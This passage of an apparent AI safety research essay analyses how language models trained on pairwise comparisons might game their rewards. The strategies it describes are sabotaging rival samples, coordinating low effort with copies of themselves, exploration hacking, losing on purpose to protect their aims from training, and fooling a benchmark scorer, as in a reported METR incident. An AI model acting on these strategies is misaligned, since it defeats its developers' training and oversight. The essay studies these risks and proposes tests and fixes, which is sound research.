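In SPO, Swamy and colleagues compare each new sample with a queue of past samples, so a sample can affect later rewards in a similar way. A deliberately bad sample would lose its own comparisons, but it would make later samples look better until it left the queue.

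Suppose the queue holds ten samples, ordinary responses score 1, and the policy deliberately writes one response that scores −5. Under Bradley–Terry, the bad response wins 0.2% of its comparisons instead of 50%, so it loses 0.498 of reward. Each of the next ten samples gains 0.0498 because one of the ten responses it is compared with is the bad one. Those gains total 0.498, the same amount the bad response lost.

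An agent that values the total reward of all its samples therefore neither gains nor loses by weakening one of them. This holds for any queue size and any response quality, because the two rewards in every comparison add up to a fixed total. If the agent discounts later rewards by 1% per step, the ten gains are worth only 0.471 to it. With a queue of 100, the gains arrive later on average and are worth 0.312. A bad response near the end of training also produces a net loss, because training stops before the response has been used as a rival for its full time in the queue.

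At the start of training, however, the algorithm fills the queue with samples that receive no reward, so an agent could write them badly without losing reward. Ten starting samples at −5 would add about 2.7 to the total reward of later, ordinary samples. Developers could prevent this by filling the queue with samples from another policy.

In Krueger and colleagues' dilemma, giving up 0.5 in reward now brings 1 at the next step, so cooperation raises the total. A bad response in the queue raises later reward only by as much as it lowered its own. Even the averaging mistake in Q-learning wouldn't favour bad responses. With a queue of one and responses that repeat 90% of the time, good responses average 0.55 and bad ones 0.45.

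Selection between policies could still favour sabotage if it were based only on each policy's final win rate against its own queue. A policy that filled its queue with gibberish and then wrote a good response would win 99.8% of its last comparisons. Carlsmith gives a similar example in which 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft and only the best performer in the final game survives. An agent that could sacrifice its earlier games to do better in the last one would have an advantage.

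Comparing every policy with the same opponents would remove this incentive in the queue. Swamy and colleagues choose the final policy on validation data, which should avoid the problem as long as the validation opponents don't come from the policy's own queue. For language models, the queue is mostly hypothetical, since a useful opponent has to answer the same prompt.

### A model that wants reward for this sample

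Carlsmith's *Why focus on schemers in particular?* describes models that want reward on the current episode and don't care what happens afterwards. If the episode is one response and its comparison, such a model wants that response to win.

A model that understood the comparison would weaken the competing sample if it could. When the code draws the samples in parallel, however, neither can affect the other, so the model can only write a better response or one that looks better to the judge.

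The model also has no reason to write a weak response to raise another sample's reward. Carlsmith makes a related point about tests of ability. Suppose developers ask a model to hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. They can easily check for the banana and reward success, so a model that seeks reward on the episode would lose reward by hiding its ability.

Developers could look for this aim with what Carlsmith calls an honest test, which offers the model a real chance to earn reward through bad behaviour. For comparisons, they could truthfully tell the model that it may edit the other response before the judge sees it. A model that aims only to get reward for this sample should damage the other response, while one that aims to give users good answers might correct it.

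The test would work only if the model believed the offer. It would also be less informative about a model with longer-term aims, which might leave the rival alone to avoid being caught.

### A model that wants reward for all its samples

A model might instead value the total reward of all its samples. In an ordinary pairwise comparison, this total is always 1, so the model can't increase it by weakening a competing sample or by writing well.

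This indifference arises because the total reward is fixed. A model with the same aim would have reason to make every response good under a frozen reward model, where each response adds its own score, but to keep some responses bad under the risk-seeking reward described earlier.

When quality makes no difference to the total, a small penalty can determine what the model does. Suppose a response scores 1 with high effort and 0 with low effort, and high effort carries a penalty of 0.1, perhaps for long reasoning. The table gives each sample's win probability minus any penalty.

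| This sample | Other sample | This sample's payoff | Other sample's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | Low effort | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| High effort | Low effort | 0.631 | 0.269 | 0.9 |
| Low effort | High effort | 0.269 | 0.631 | 0.9 |
| High effort | High effort | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. High effort gives a sample 0.131 more whichever choice the other sample makes, but both do better if both choose low effort. (If effort cost more than 0.231, low effort would be better for each sample individually too, and there would be no dilemma.)

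A model that coordinated its responses to get the highest total would put low effort into both. It wouldn't sabotage either one, because making a response even worse would only move reward to the other, and any effort spent on sabotage would lower the total.

Two samples could coordinate without exchanging messages. Both come from the same weights and the same prompt, so reasoning that leads one to choose low effort will often lead the other to do the same. Even a model that wants reward only for the current sample might reason that the other will match its choice. It would then compare 0.5 if both choose low effort with 0.4 if both choose high effort, and choose low effort.

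Policy-gradient training works against this weakening. When the policy writes some responses with high effort and others with low effort, the high-effort ones receive 0.131 more reward on average, so their probability rises. Carlsmith compares such updates to causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. The update gives a sample no credit for the fact that the competing sample probably reflects the same choice.

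In Krueger and colleagues' dilemma, this tendency made agents defect and end up with less reward. Here it helps the developers, because a sample defects by making an effort.

The correction requires the policy to try high effort occasionally. If one response in a thousand uses high effort, about one in 125 groups of eight contains at least one such response. Training can reinforce these responses when they appear, though progress would be slow at first, but it cannot reinforce them if the policy never produces any. Carlsmith discusses this possibility as exploration hacking, where a model keeps training from finding a behaviour by refusing to show it.

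Slack also wouldn't show in the policy's win rate against itself, so developers would need a fixed opponent or some other measure of quality to notice it.

### A model that wants to shape its future weights

A model could also care about what training turns it into. Reward would then matter as a means of shaping itself, because the winning response changes the weights. Such a model would care which response won and what tendencies that response expressed.

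A weak competing response has no particular value to this model. If reinforcing either response would change the weights in a way that suits its aims, it has little reason to weaken one of them. It might have a reason to make a response lose, even a good one, if reinforcing that response would change the model in a way that conflicts with its aims. It might also accept a lower reward now for a better chance of keeping those aims.

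Carlsmith suggests that a model's aims might extend beyond the episode because goals don't come with time limits by default. A model that learns to solve maths problems in five-minute episodes may also aim for them to be solved after the five minutes are up. But training penalises such an aim whenever it reduces reward on the episode. If the model spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, it fails the task and the update discourages the letter.

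A response that deliberately loses to help later samples faces the same penalty. It gets less reward now, and the update makes it less likely. An interest in other samples that never affects the model's responses would not be penalized, so training could leave it in place.

Developers can test a model for long-term aims by offering it a smaller reward now in exchange for more of what it wants later, and then train it not to accept. Carlsmith warns that this becomes less reliable once the model understands that it is in training, since it may then refuse the trade to keep training from changing its aims.

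### Do trained models pursue reward?

The agents in the July 2026 incident that METR investigated tried hard to fool a benchmark's scorer, so recent models can put a lot of effort into passing a test. But they were also willing to take risks for each other, which suggests that they didn't care only about their own results.

However, the agents weren't competing, so the incident doesn't show whether a model would lower one sample's reward to raise another's in a comparison. The agents may also have helped because other agents asked them to, and not because they valued a shared total.

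Reward hacking during training is weaker evidence about a model's aims, because the policy that Baldo and colleagues trained didn't need to want reward, or know that it existed, to learn to write "galactic" in its stories.

A more direct test could give a language model the effort dilemma and explain the payoffs truthfully. Researchers could vary whether the other response came from the same model or an unrelated one. If the model made less effort only against its own copies, that would suggest it was coordinating with them or giving weight to their reward. A second version could let the model damage the other response, which would help show whether it acts to make its own sample win or to raise the total reward.
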